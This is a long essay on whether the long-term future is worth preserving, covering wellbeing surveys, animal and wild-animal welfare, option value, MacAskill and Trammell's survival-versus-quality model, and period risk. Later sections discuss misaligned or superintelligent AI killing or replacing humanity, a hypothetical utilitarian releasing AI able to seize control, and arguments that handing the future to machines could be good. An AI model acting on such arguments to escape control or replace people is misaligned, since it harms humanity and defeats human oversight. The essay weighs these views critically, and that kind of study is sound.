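Each year, the Gallup World Poll asks roughly 1,000 people in each country to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by their average answers from 2023 to 2025. The averages run from 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland, with India at 4.5, China at 6.1 and the United States at 6.8. Since 2006–2010, the average has risen significantly in 79 countries and fallen significantly in 41. People report enjoyment, laughter and learning something interesting about twice as often as worry, sadness and anger, although negative emotions are becoming more common in every region.

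These scores don't show whether people's lives are worth living, because nobody knows which rung corresponds to zero welfare. In a small British pilot survey for the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, people said on average that they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3, and neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3. The institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists other estimates of the point where life stops being worth living, which range from 0.56, in a survey in Ghana and Kenya, to 2.49. None of the samples had more than 80 people.

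If zero welfare is at 1.3, every country's average is above it, though Afghanistan's is only just above. If it is at 5.3, 53 of the 147 averages are below it, including those of India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The higher figure is hard to believe, since someone can be lukewarm about their life and still be very glad to have it. But the lower ones may be too low. People who say they would rather be alive may be thinking of their children or afraid of dying, and neither reason shows that their lives are good for them.

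Another difficulty is that the ladder stops at 0. If zero welfare is at 1.3, all bad lives have to fit between 0 and 1.3, so someone with a life at −190 could only answer 0, the same answer someone with a slightly bad life could give. The surveys therefore provide fairly good evidence about the 99 people in the example but almost none about the hundredth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider suicide, which accounts for 1.7% of deaths in the United States. That figure may understate how many people find their lives not worth living, because such people may stay alive for their families, because they fear hell, or because a failed attempt could leave them disabled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think that human welfare is positive on average and will probably improve, partly because richer societies can spend more on mental health. They admit that measured happiness has risen little, if at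 all, recently, while many other indicators have improved.

### Farmed and wild animals

Humans are a tiny minority of the animals that may be able to suffer. In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that for each living human there were three or four farmed land animals, 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders.

They think the average farmed animal probably has a life not worth living, since 93% are on factory farms. Chickens reared for meat grow so heavy that their joints may hurt for the last two weeks of their lives, and many pigs and hens can hardly move. But farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and domestication has made them less prone to stress than wild animals. Experts disagree about particular species. The book *Compassion, by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as bad but those of beef cattle,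 dairy cows and even meat chickens as good.

Animal farming may matter little in the long run if people switch to plant-based or lab-grown meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say this seems more likely than not, but meat consumption per person had been growing for more than 50 years when they wrote.

Wild animals are harder to judge. Most are small and belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, often painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people who count animal welfare would judge the total for wild animals to be negative, but they stress how little anyone knows about it.

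To combine all this, they built a model of a future in which a civilization like ours settles space and takes animals with it. Nobody knows how to compare a beetle's experience with a person's, so they tried two ways of weighting them. The future is good on balance if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate the total, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

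A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the sign changes. Suppose a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has 100,000. An insect then counts for a millionth of a human if we weight by neuron count, but a thousandth if we weight by its square root. Suppose also that each human alive contributes 10 units, and each insect would contribute −2 if it counted as much as a human. It then takes 5 million insects to cancel out one human by neuron count, but only 5,000 by the square root. If the future contains a million insects for every person, it is good overall by neuron count and bad overall by the square root.

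There are far more than 5 million insects per person today, so even with insects weighted by neuron count, the future comes out good in this calculation only if the ratio of insects to people falls a long way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect it to fall considerably. Their result also depends on guesses about how good human lives will be, how bad insect lives are, and whether people will ever improve the lives of wild animals. They say that changing these guesses could reverse the result again.

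Whether the estimate is positive or negative can also depend on where people live. On Earth, humans have affected wild animals mainly by reducing their numbers through habitat destruction, which is a benefit if those animals' lives are bad. In space, humans might increase wild animal numbers. A civilization able to cross interstellar distances may not resemble ours at all. The model leaves out digital minds and extrapolates from only 200 years of industrial history.

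### What future agents would want

The second method assumes much less about who will exist. Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from the fact that technology lets people get more of what they want, and divide the possible wants of future agents into three kinds. Agents could want what we would want after careful reflection. They could want the opposite. Or they could want things that we neither value nor mind. (They call these parallel, anti-parallel and orthogonal preferences.)

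The opposite seems by far the least likely of the three. Of the countless things an agent could want, very few are the exact reverse of what someone else values. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have nothing against happiness as such. Far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer, though cruelty and hatred are real, and societies ban hurting people much more often than helping them. So if powerful agents deliberately affect the welfare of others, we should expect them to do far more good than harm. We should also expect them to look after themselves, and they usually gain by cooperating.

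Natural selection might remove concern for others, leaving only agents who want power. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to do good in the distant future has good reason to gather resources now, and can compete with a selfish rival on nearly equal terms. Brian Tomasik, who also writes about the long-term future, accepts the logic but points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so it would be surprising if they had much more later.

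A more serious worry is harm that nobody intends. People who eat cheap chicken don't want chickens to suffer, slave owners mostly wanted labour, and governments often go to war for territory. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that in each case the harm to the victims was greater than the benefit to those who caused it. A future civilization might similarly harm animals it spreads to other planets, or conscious programs it creates to do work or run experiments.

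They reply that resources aimed at welfare would affect it much more than resources aimed at something else. Agents who wanted to create happiness could design minds for intense happiness, whereas an indifferent agent would design minds for the job and make them happy or unhappy only by accident. Suppose future agents spend 10% of their resources on making others happy and 0.25% on making others suffer, the 40-to-1 ratio that Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume elsewhere. If each 1% spent on either goal produces 100 units of happiness or suffering, the net result is 1,000 − 25 = 975 units of happiness. To cancel that out, the other 89.75% would have to cause about 11 units of suffering per 1% of resources.

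But if agents spend only 1% on making others happy, with the same ratio, about one unit of accidental suffering for each 1% is enough. The argument therefore depends on a fair amount of altruism as well as very little malice. It also depends on accidental suffering being mild, but evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure. Painful events are usually shorter, so they may have to be stronger to teach an animal the same lesson, and one injury can harm an animal more than any single meal can help it. Designed minds need not inherit this imbalance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for such minds would help a lot, because their makers could probably remove most of the suffering without losing much of the work.

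They conclude that settling space would be good in expectation on most views that add up welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They expect good futures to be further above zero than bad ones are below it, because only in good futures would anyone put large resources into deliberately creating value or disvalue. They don't claim that most futures will be good.

### Anthis's case for doubt

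Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, thinks that Brauner and Grosse-Holz left out much of the relevant evidence. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, sets out six arguments on each side:

| For a good future | For a bad future |
|---|---|
| Violence, poverty, disease and oppression have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming each other and other animals |
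| People want good more than bad, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status, revenge and entertainment, often at others' expense |
| Evolution can favour altruism | Evolution tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Beings who can suffer may usually be able to protect themselves | Most of them may be powerless |
| Even selfish agents gain from cooperation | Agents may threaten to create suffering, and sometimes carry out the threat |
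| Future people may discover moral truths and act on them | Wealth often fails to make people happy |

Another 11 considerations could point either way, such as whether suffering is simpler to produce than happiness and where zero is on the scale of welfare.

Several of these arguments rely on the same facts. Factory farming, for instance, is evidence that great harm can happen without anyone wanting it, which weakens the argument from good intentions. But humans could end it and choose not to, so one could also count the harm as intended. Anthis warns against counting such evidence twice and divides it between the arguments it supports.

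The decline of violence and poverty is the table's best evidence for optimism, but it mostly concerns humans. Anthis doubts that we can infer much from it about factory-farmed animals or digital minds, which could be small, strange and without political power. The fourth row may matter most for the same reason. Cooperation protects those who have something to offer, and a mind that someone else created and controls may have nothing to offer.

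Anthis gave each argument a score and combined the scores in several ways, using other people's estimates as well as his own. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are shares of the methods and estimates he tried, so they don't imply a 70% chance that the future will be bad. He advises treating all such numbers with great skepticism. A confident estimate would have to ignore many of the arguments on his list, but scores like these are too subjective to overturn the argument about what future agents will want. They are more useful as a reason to keep the expected value of the future well below what the number of future lives alone might suggest.

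### Leaving the decision to our descendants

If it is hard to tell whether the future will be good, a natural response is to keep humanity going and let wiser people decide later. They could still choose not to settle space, or even to have no more children, but nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Rozendal's master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), points out that this works only if our descendants are both able to change course and willing to do so for moral reasons. But a civilization that wise and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The futures we should fear are those run by people or machines who don't care or can't cooperate, and who would not use the option.

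Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for a future in which humans settle space. They give equal chances to two moral views that we might accept after reflection, and to two kinds of agent who might be in charge:

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

The average of the four values is −3.75. Good agents who found that preventing suffering mattered most would stay at home, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 doesn't change because indifferent agents would go anyway. The option to stay at home has some value, but not enough to make survival worthwhile.

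In another model, they put the value of the future between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option added 0.07. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on zero, descendants who always chose correctly would add about 0.22, so the option added roughly a third of the benefit of perfect judgement. The option is worth more to someone whose doubts are mainly about ethics, since good descendants might resolve those doubts. It is worth nothing if the doubt is whether our descendants will care at all.

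Anthis calls the option value argument circular because it assumes that humanity will use this option well, while people who doubt the value of survival do so largely because they expect humanity to use its options badly. He adds that the option may not last. Once self-copying probes are spreading through the galaxy, nobody can call them back, and a society can't easily decide to end itself. The circularity objection is weaker when a pessimist fears aliens or blind evolution more than human choices. Still, option value seems to add only modestly to the case for survival for people who are already fairly optimistic, and it does little to answer a pessimist.

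### How work against extinction changes the future

The discussion so far has considered only whether survival is good, but efforts to prevent extinction have other effects too. Most things that could kill everyone, such as pandemics and nuclear wars, are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions and leave a damaged civilization behind. Preventing these disasters therefore changes the quality of the future as well as the chance that humanity survives.

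Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a civilization that has recovered from such a disaster to be worse than ours. Survivors might be less tolerant and more warlike, and might develop dangerous technologies in an arms race. They roughly estimate that preventing these lesser catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. But Christiano thinks a rebuilt civilization would achieve most of what ours could have.

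Whether civilizations that recover from collapse would be worse than ours matters most to pessimists. Suppose our future is worth −10 units, and a future after collapse and recovery is worth −12. Across a million possible histories, a programme prevents one extinction, which is bad by 10 units, and ten recoverable collapses, which is good by 2 units each, or 20 in total. The programme is then worth having even for someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. If recovered civilizations were no worse than ours, the programme would do harm by that person's standards.

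Advanced AI is an exception, because an AI hostile or indifferent to humans might be more likely to kill everyone than to cause a partial collapse. It might also settle space itself, so human extinction would not necessarily leave the universe empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that work against extinction tends to promote peace and international cooperation, which lowers the risk of very bad futures. That is plausible for efforts to prevent great-power war, but less obvious for, say, stockpiling protective equipment.

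### Survival multiplied by quality

Even an optimist has to decide whether to spend the next dollar on making survival more likely or on making the future better. In the research group Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the two with a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

S is the chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, and F is the expected value of the future if we do. Their scale sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, so it is extraordinarily good but not perfect. An existential catastrophe is any event that makes it almost certain that the future's value will be within 0.001 of zero. They take the chance of surviving later centuries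 as fixed, and assume that F is positive.

Suppose S, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, is 0.8, and F, the value of the future if we avoid it, is 0.1 on a scale where the best feasible future is 1. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

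If the 8,000 billion units in the running example are a tenth of what is feasible, the best feasible future is worth 80,000 billion. Removing the 20% extinction risk gains 1,600 billion units, while achieving the best feasible future with that risk still in place gains 57,600 billion.

In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), so the quality of the future offers more room for improvement whenever F is smaller than S:

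| S | F | Gain from perfecting the future ÷ gain from ensuring survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The first four rows use values from MacAskill and Trammell, and the last shows the result if a surviving humanity is likely to do nearly as well as it could.

### Where the two numbers come from

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supports the 0.8 with surveys of AI researchers and forecasting exercises, but the 0.1 depends on philosophical argument. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew might get there because the island is large and close, just as most futures might be close to the best. They might navigate well, just as people might come to agree on what is best and aim for it. Or a few of them might go ahead in smaller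 boats, just as a few people who care might get most of what they want by bargaining with the rest.

They doubt all three. They argue that the island is small because a society could get most things right and still lose most of the possible value through one mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. For example, if value is the product of five separate factors and a society achieves 60% on each, it gets only about 8% of the possible value.

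An F of 0.1 is compatible with good lives, since MacAskill thinks the future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. F therefore depends heavily on what one thinks the best feasible future is like. Someone who believes that value keeps growing with every galaxy full of ecstatic minds will put F very low, while someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world is already close to the best possible will put it high, and the ratio of 36 will no longer hold. The ratio is thus better evidence of what a demanding view of value implies than of how people should spend their money.

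The risk of catastrophe and F may also be linked, because a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the well-run kind, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 0.19. In the badly run kind, the risk is 38% and F is 0.01. The averages are still 20% and 0.1. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future they saved has an expected value of only 0.019. Preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it first seemed.

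MacAskill and Trammell add in a footnote that F could be negative in the worlds that need saving, even though it is positive overall. Preventing extinction would then do harm. They also give a reason why the future might instead be more valuable in those worlds. If computers can do much more with the same hardware than we now think, AI might be more dangerous, but a good future could also contain far more value.

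### Is the future's quality something we can change?

Working on a large problem is worthwhile only if the work can make a difference. David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that we know roughly what could cause extinction and have some idea how to prevent it, but that no single intervention controls how good the next million years will be. He adds that an action that helps in one plausible future may do harm in another, and that there is little historical evidence of anyone deliberately steering a civilization over such long periods.

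Commenters on Manheim's essay pointed to the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the civil rights movement. These did improve the future, but their supporters were mostly trying to change laws in their own time, and nobody knows whether the gains will last for thousands of years. Another commenter suggested that powerful AI systems with stable goals could preserve good values indefinitely. Manheim replied that work to prevent extinction already includes making such systems safe.

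MacAskill and Trammell think tractability is the weakest point in their case. Most people want to survive, and official US figures for the value of a life imply that the country should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in it dies. Few people have a similar interest in who gets to use distant galaxies, and some might oppose rights for AI systems because those rights would disadvantage them. A single country can stockpile masks, but rules for space or for digital minds probably need international agreement. The work may also take longer than the time left before AI transforms society.

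Forethought estimates that improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving the odds of survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. MacAskill and Trammell say they are least certain of the tractability figure. They are encouraged by AI safety, which also once looked hopeless to them and now supports dozens of organisations.

If the two factors cancelled out exactly, the ratios in the table would determine which work does more good, and improving the quality of the future would come first whenever F is below S. If Manheim is right that improving the future is a thousand times less tractable, a tenfold advantage in neglectedness would still leave a factor of 100 against it. Work on survival would then do more good at a ratio of 36 and less good at 361. Whether F is 0.1 or 0.05, survival would come first if the risk of catastrophe this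 century is 20%, and quality would come first if the risk is 5%. MacAskill and Trammell consider estimates of this risk from 1% to 35% reasonable.

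## What would exist if humans died out

MacAskill and Trammell put the value of extinction at zero, which is right only if nothing that matters comes after us. Other animals might survive and evolve a civilization, aliens might settle the space our descendants would have used, or machines might replace us. In any of these cases, preventing human extinction is worth the value of the human future minus the value of whatever would have taken its place.

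In the running example, the human future is worth 8,000 billion units. Suppose that successors who took over all of it would also number 1,000 billion, with an average welfare of 8 if they were happy and −8 if they were miserable. Suppose too that surviving animals have a 10% chance of producing such a civilization, that aliens would certainly arrive but fill only half the space, and that machines would certainly fill all of it. Leaving out the harm to people now alive, preventing human extinction is worth the following, in billions of units:

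| Successors | Conscious and happy | Conscious and miserable | Not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,200 | 8,800 | 8,000 |
| Aliens | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Machines | 0 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

If successors without consciousness replaced humans, the loss would be as great as if nothing did, because on most accounts of welfare nothing can go well or badly for them. Human survival is worth more if the successors would be miserable, and less if they would be happy. Someone who thinks that machines replacing humans would have a 30% chance of being happy, a 10% chance of being miserable and a 60% chance of being unconscious would value preventing that replacement at 6,400 billion units.

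On the strict person-affecting view, later humans do not count, and neither do the beings that evolve or are built to replace them. In every case, the only loss that counts is the 32 billion units that people now alive would lose by dying early.

### Animals and aliens

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the Earth has hundreds of millions of years left in which another species could develop technology. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, a civilization that started 100 million years late would lose only a tenth of a billion-year future. Whether one would arise at all matters far more, but nobody knows how likely that is, because only one species on Earth has ever built a technological civilization.

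For a total utilitarian, one disaster that kills all 8 billion people could therefore be much worse than another. A pathogen that spared crows and octopuses would leave some chance of another civilization, while an asteroid that sterilized the planet would leave none. The surviving animals would also have their own welfare, good or bad. If crows are conscious, their civilized descendants almost certainly would be too, so the last column of the table matters less for animals than for machines.

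Aliens differ from the other successors because they might exist whether or not we survive. If they are happy, human survival adds only the lives that aliens would not have replaced. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still think we should prefer our own descendants. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend on human culture and the structure of human brains, so future humans are more likely than aliens to share them.

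They imagine two people, Ana and Chris. Ana expects a human future in space to be bad, so by this reasoning she should expect an alien one to be worse. Chris expects a human future to be good, and for him an alien one might be good or bad. Suppose there is a 25% chance that aliens would take our place. If Ana puts the human future at −10 and the alien one at −20, extinction has an expected value of −5, so preventing it does 5 units of harm instead of the 10 it would do if no aliens replaced us. If Chris puts the human future at 10 and the alien one at either 4 or −4, preventing extinction is worth 9 or 11 instead of 10. On their rough estimates, pessimists like Ana should move considerably towards preventing extinction, and optimists like Chris should move moderately away from it.

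Ana's change of mind doesn't require aliens to be worse than us. If they were equally bad, preventing extinction would do 7.5 units of harm, which is still less than 10. But if they were happy, her case against human survival would be stronger. She may also doubt that shared values protect anyone, given factory farming.

### Equally happy machines

Sidgwick counted every being that can feel pleasure or pain. If machines can feel them, a total utilitarian has to count their welfare the same as ours. If equally happy machines took the place of the later humans, the only remaining loss would be the harm to people now alive. In the example, that is 32 billion units, about 0.4% of the original loss. Machines with an average welfare of 8.04 instead of 8 would more than make up for it.

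The idea that replacement by machines could be desirable is older than current AI. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits it to Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, writing in 1988 and 1994. Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction. He reasons that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves, and that one way may be to devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives than ours. His argument assumes that we could give these creatures whatever traits we chose. It also works only if humans would be in the way, which is less plausible if the machines can live somewhere else.

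Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, uses the same reasoning against a common argument for delaying advanced AI. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed assumed that a catastrophe would leave the reachable universe empty. An asteroid might do that, but machines that killed us would probably go on to build a civilization. Barnett compares this to one human generation replacing another, in which everyone alive also dies and others take over. He thinks the killing would be a disaster for its victims, but he regards any further attachment to the human species as a bias in favour of our own kind.

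A utilitarian could still favour humans on the grounds that misaligned machines, whose goals differ from those their makers intended, would create less welfare. Barnett sees no strong reason to expect this:

- Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. It may therefore arise in many kinds of complex mind.
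- A machine could enjoy achieving an odd goal, much as some people enjoy owning a luxury watch.
- Machines that learn from human writing would pick up many human moral ideas.
- Humans are not very utilitarian themselves. They mostly spend money on themselves and their families, and many would rather keep a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds.

He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of getting AI to share human preferences is unclear and may be close to zero. He accepts that a consistent utilitarian case for delay is possible, but thinks advocates of delay rarely make one.

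### Would machines do as well as we would?

Critics answer Barnett with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. If humans shape the future and each set they hold gets equal weight, yours gets a weight of one in 1,000. If machines shape it instead and hold 1,000 sets drawn at random, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that yours is among them, so its expected weight is one in a million. On this model, human control looks a thousand times better to someone with utilitarian values.

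The thousandfold advantage depends mostly on treating machine values as a random draw. If learning from human writing gives machines an even chance of having utilitarian values, the advantage is only twofold. Barnett adds that values also drift between human generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. His critics reply that we share far more background with future humans than with machines, so we should expect human values to drift less.

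They also appeal to the idea that resources aimed at welfare produce far more of it than ordinary work and consumption do. Some humans want to create minds that flourish, but we don't know whether any machines would. Barnett replies that a machine that selfishly makes itself blissful adds as much welfare as one that makes another machine blissful. That is true for each machine, but a selfish one has little reason to create others.

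Barnett thinks we know too little about machine civilizations to say whether they would be better or worse than ours, so we should suspend judgement. But we know that humans are conscious, and we don't know this about machines. If machines have a 50% chance of being conscious, they would have to be twice as happy or twice as numerous as us, if conscious, to match our expected welfare. They might well be, since computers could run far more minds than the Earth can feed. So doubt about machine consciousness is a reason not to treat the two civilizations as exactly equal, but it doesn't settle which would be better.

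Even a conscious machine might have no welfare. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, a philosopher describes an organism fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no thoughts or emotions, and he is inclined to say that consciousness alone does not make it matter morally. A machine like this belongs in the last column of the table. But some utilitarians think what matters is whether beings get what they want, so they might attribute welfare to a machine that has preferences but no experiences.

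Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on nearly every moral view, a future shaped by human values would be better than one shaped by a misaligned AI, which might not care whether the digital minds it put to work suffered. They consider this an especially good reason for pessimists to work on AI safety. The argument is persuasive if the AI's goals have nothing to do with welfare, but Barnett doubts that machines trained on human writing would be so indifferent to it.

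### Extinction by superintelligence

As a test case, Torres asks how the three families of position would judge an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that killed everyone within a week. Torres doubts this will happen.

On equivalence views, the judgement depends entirely on how humanity ends, so an attack with drones and pathogens would be terrible. But if the machine used good arguments to convince everyone that Benatar is right, and people freely stopped having children, there would be nothing bad about our species fading away over 120 years. The machine's happiness afterwards would make no difference to either judgement.

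People with further-loss views would consider even the voluntary ending very bad, though perhaps less bad than the violent one. Many of them would also care what kind of being the machine is. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they are not biological. A superintelligence that fitted this description could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction in their sense. Torres says this would be more like genocide than the murder of all humanity. For a total utilitarian, the value of the outcome depends on how much welfare the machine and its successors have, whether or not they are called human. If they have none, all the welfare that future humans would have had is lost without replacement.

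Most pro-extinctionists would condemn the violent ending and welcome the voluntary one, especially if the machine did little damage to the environment. But if a machine remains, they can be less sure that the world would be better without humans. Those who want extinction to end suffering would be disappointed if the machine could suffer or created minds that could, and those who want to protect other species would have to worry about how it used the Earth's resources.

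### Utilitarians at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, fears that some people building AI might act on the argument for replacement. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he claims many of them accept total utilitarianism or lean heavily towards it. Critics of utilitarianism have long imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure from any resource than we do that utilitarians should give it everything. Hendrycks thinks conscious machines could become real utility monsters.

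Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman call such beings "super-beneficiaries", and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Hendrycks says this shows whom utilitarians would choose if they could not have both. But the compromise also means that utilitarians would gain little by getting rid of humans. If a machine future is worth 8,000 billion units, 0.01% of it is worth 0.8 billion, a fortieth of what the living would lose by dying early. A total utilitarian who could share the universe on those terms would do so, even if the machines were ten times as happy.

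Hendrycks mainly worries that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. He imagines that the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian who thought this would deprive future machines of an enormous amount of happiness might release AI systems able to take control, and accept some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks doesn't claim that utilitarians in the industry want humans to die out.

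One of the writers he criticizes is Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that wise machines should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Adelstein guesses that a future under human control would have less than 1% of the value of one run by machines that had found the correct morality. Someone who took this guess literally and went by expected value would accept a 90% chance of losing everything in return for a 10% chance of the better future.

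Bentham's Bulldog recommends a much more cautious approach than that gamble. He would first want strong evidence that the machines have no hidden aims, that their preferences are stable but still respond to good arguments, and that they have made good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. Humans could keep the resources near the Earth while machines used distant space. Waiting makes sense on the total view, because a century's delay would lose only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. Hendrycks's worry is most serious when a utilitarian believes that waiting would rule out the machine future forever, as a permanent ban might.

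It is hard to say how many people in the industry would take such a risk. The AI Frontiers essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior to us, and about 5% because they think AI would be fitter to survive. The essay offers no survey to support these estimates. A person can also think that machines could be morally better than people without being a total utilitarian. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, whom Hendrycks counts among those who value intelligence more than welfare, has said that our extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back.

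Participants in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of the essay, replied that machines may be incapable of welfare, or their lives may be bad, so a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control. They also argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals, which need not include anyone's happiness, so even someone whose only aim was to fill the universe with happy machines would have to solve the alignment problem first. Another participant objected that a misaligned machine could wipe us out and be very good at making itself happy, which is possible but not something to rely on.

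One participant also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusion. Impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that too. The comparison shows that an unwelcome conclusion isn't enough to refute a principle, particularly when the people judging it have something to lose. But freeing slaves didn't require killing their owners. People can reasonably give up the belief that all welfare counts equally if they are more confident that replacing humanity would be wrong.

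### Caring by connection

Hendrycks's own alternative weights everyone's welfare by how closely they are connected to the person or community making the choice. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, writes this as

S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the welfare of individual *i*, and c(i) is that individual's connectedness, a number between 0 and 1. An egoist gives a weight of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight.

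Connectedness measures how much of your identity someone else carries, including your memories, values and shared history. When several people carry the same piece, each gets an equal share of it. Suppose your identity has ten equal pieces. Six are memories that only you have, two you share with your spouse alone, and two are things like language that you share with a billion people. You get 6 + 1 = 7 tenths, your spouse gets 1 tenth, and the last 2 tenths are divided among so many people that each gets almost nothing.

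Splitting the credit is meant to prevent replacement. Suppose a community has 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10, and newcomers would share only the generic fifth of its identity. The community scores 10. If 90 billion machines with a welfare of 0.1 join it, they take nine-tenths of the generic credit, or 18% of the total, and the score falls to about 8.2. No number of machines could take more than 20%, so numbers cannot make up for low welfare. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion.

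The formula gives much less protection against replacement by extremely happy machines. If those 90 billion machines had a welfare of 1,000, their 18% would raise the score to about 188. If the humans then died out and the machines carried on only the generic fifth, the score would be 200, twenty times the starting score. Hendrycks says a utility monster would have no connection to the community, but a machine that learned from human writing would surely have some. To rule out this kind of replacement, he would need to cap welfare or justify putting the machines' connectedness very close to zero.

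Eigenism is also incompatible with most of the utilitarian case against extinction. Information degrades as one generation passes it to the next, so connectedness fades with time. Hendrycks thinks we owe a great deal to our children and grandchildren but far less to beings a million years from now, who would be strangers to us. Someone who accepts this cannot agree with Parfit that losing the distant future is by far the worst part of extinction.

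The most common objection is that the theory permits favouritism. People may feel more connected to others of their own sex, race or nation, so caring in proportion to connectedness seems to justify prejudice. Hendrycks replies that millions of people share such traits, so each person gets almost no credit for them. That limits how much race or nationality can matter compared with family and friendship, but not how much it can matter between two strangers. In his illustrative estimates, a stranger from your own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one. The family dog has a connectedness of 0.0038, while all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together have 0.0049. A benefit to the dog therefore counts for as much as the same benefit to each of 6 billion foreigners.

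Hendrycks calls these figures rough and adds that we have strong reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone gains from a society that restrains cruelty. But this argument depends largely on how restraint benefits us and those close to us, so it gives us little reason not to harm people who are too weak or too distant to affect our lives.

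## Allowing for risk that continues after this century

The running example assumes that all 1,000 billion later people will live if humanity survives this century. But preventing extinction this century does nothing to reduce the risk in later centuries. Suppose the later people would live over 100 centuries, 10 billion in each, so each century is worth 80 billion units. If each of those centuries has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, and counts only if humanity reaches the end of it, the expected value of the later lives is about 320 billion units instead of 8,000 billion. At a risk of 1% per century, it is about 5,000 billion.

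### One century at a time

Philosophers call the chance of extinction within one stretch of time, given survival until then, the period risk. Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised a simple model of its effects, which Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward*. Each century is worth v if humanity gets to the end of it, every century has the same risk r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of completing one century is 1 − r, the chance of completing two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

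v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future beyond, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

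fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk adds 0.5v whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is then likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

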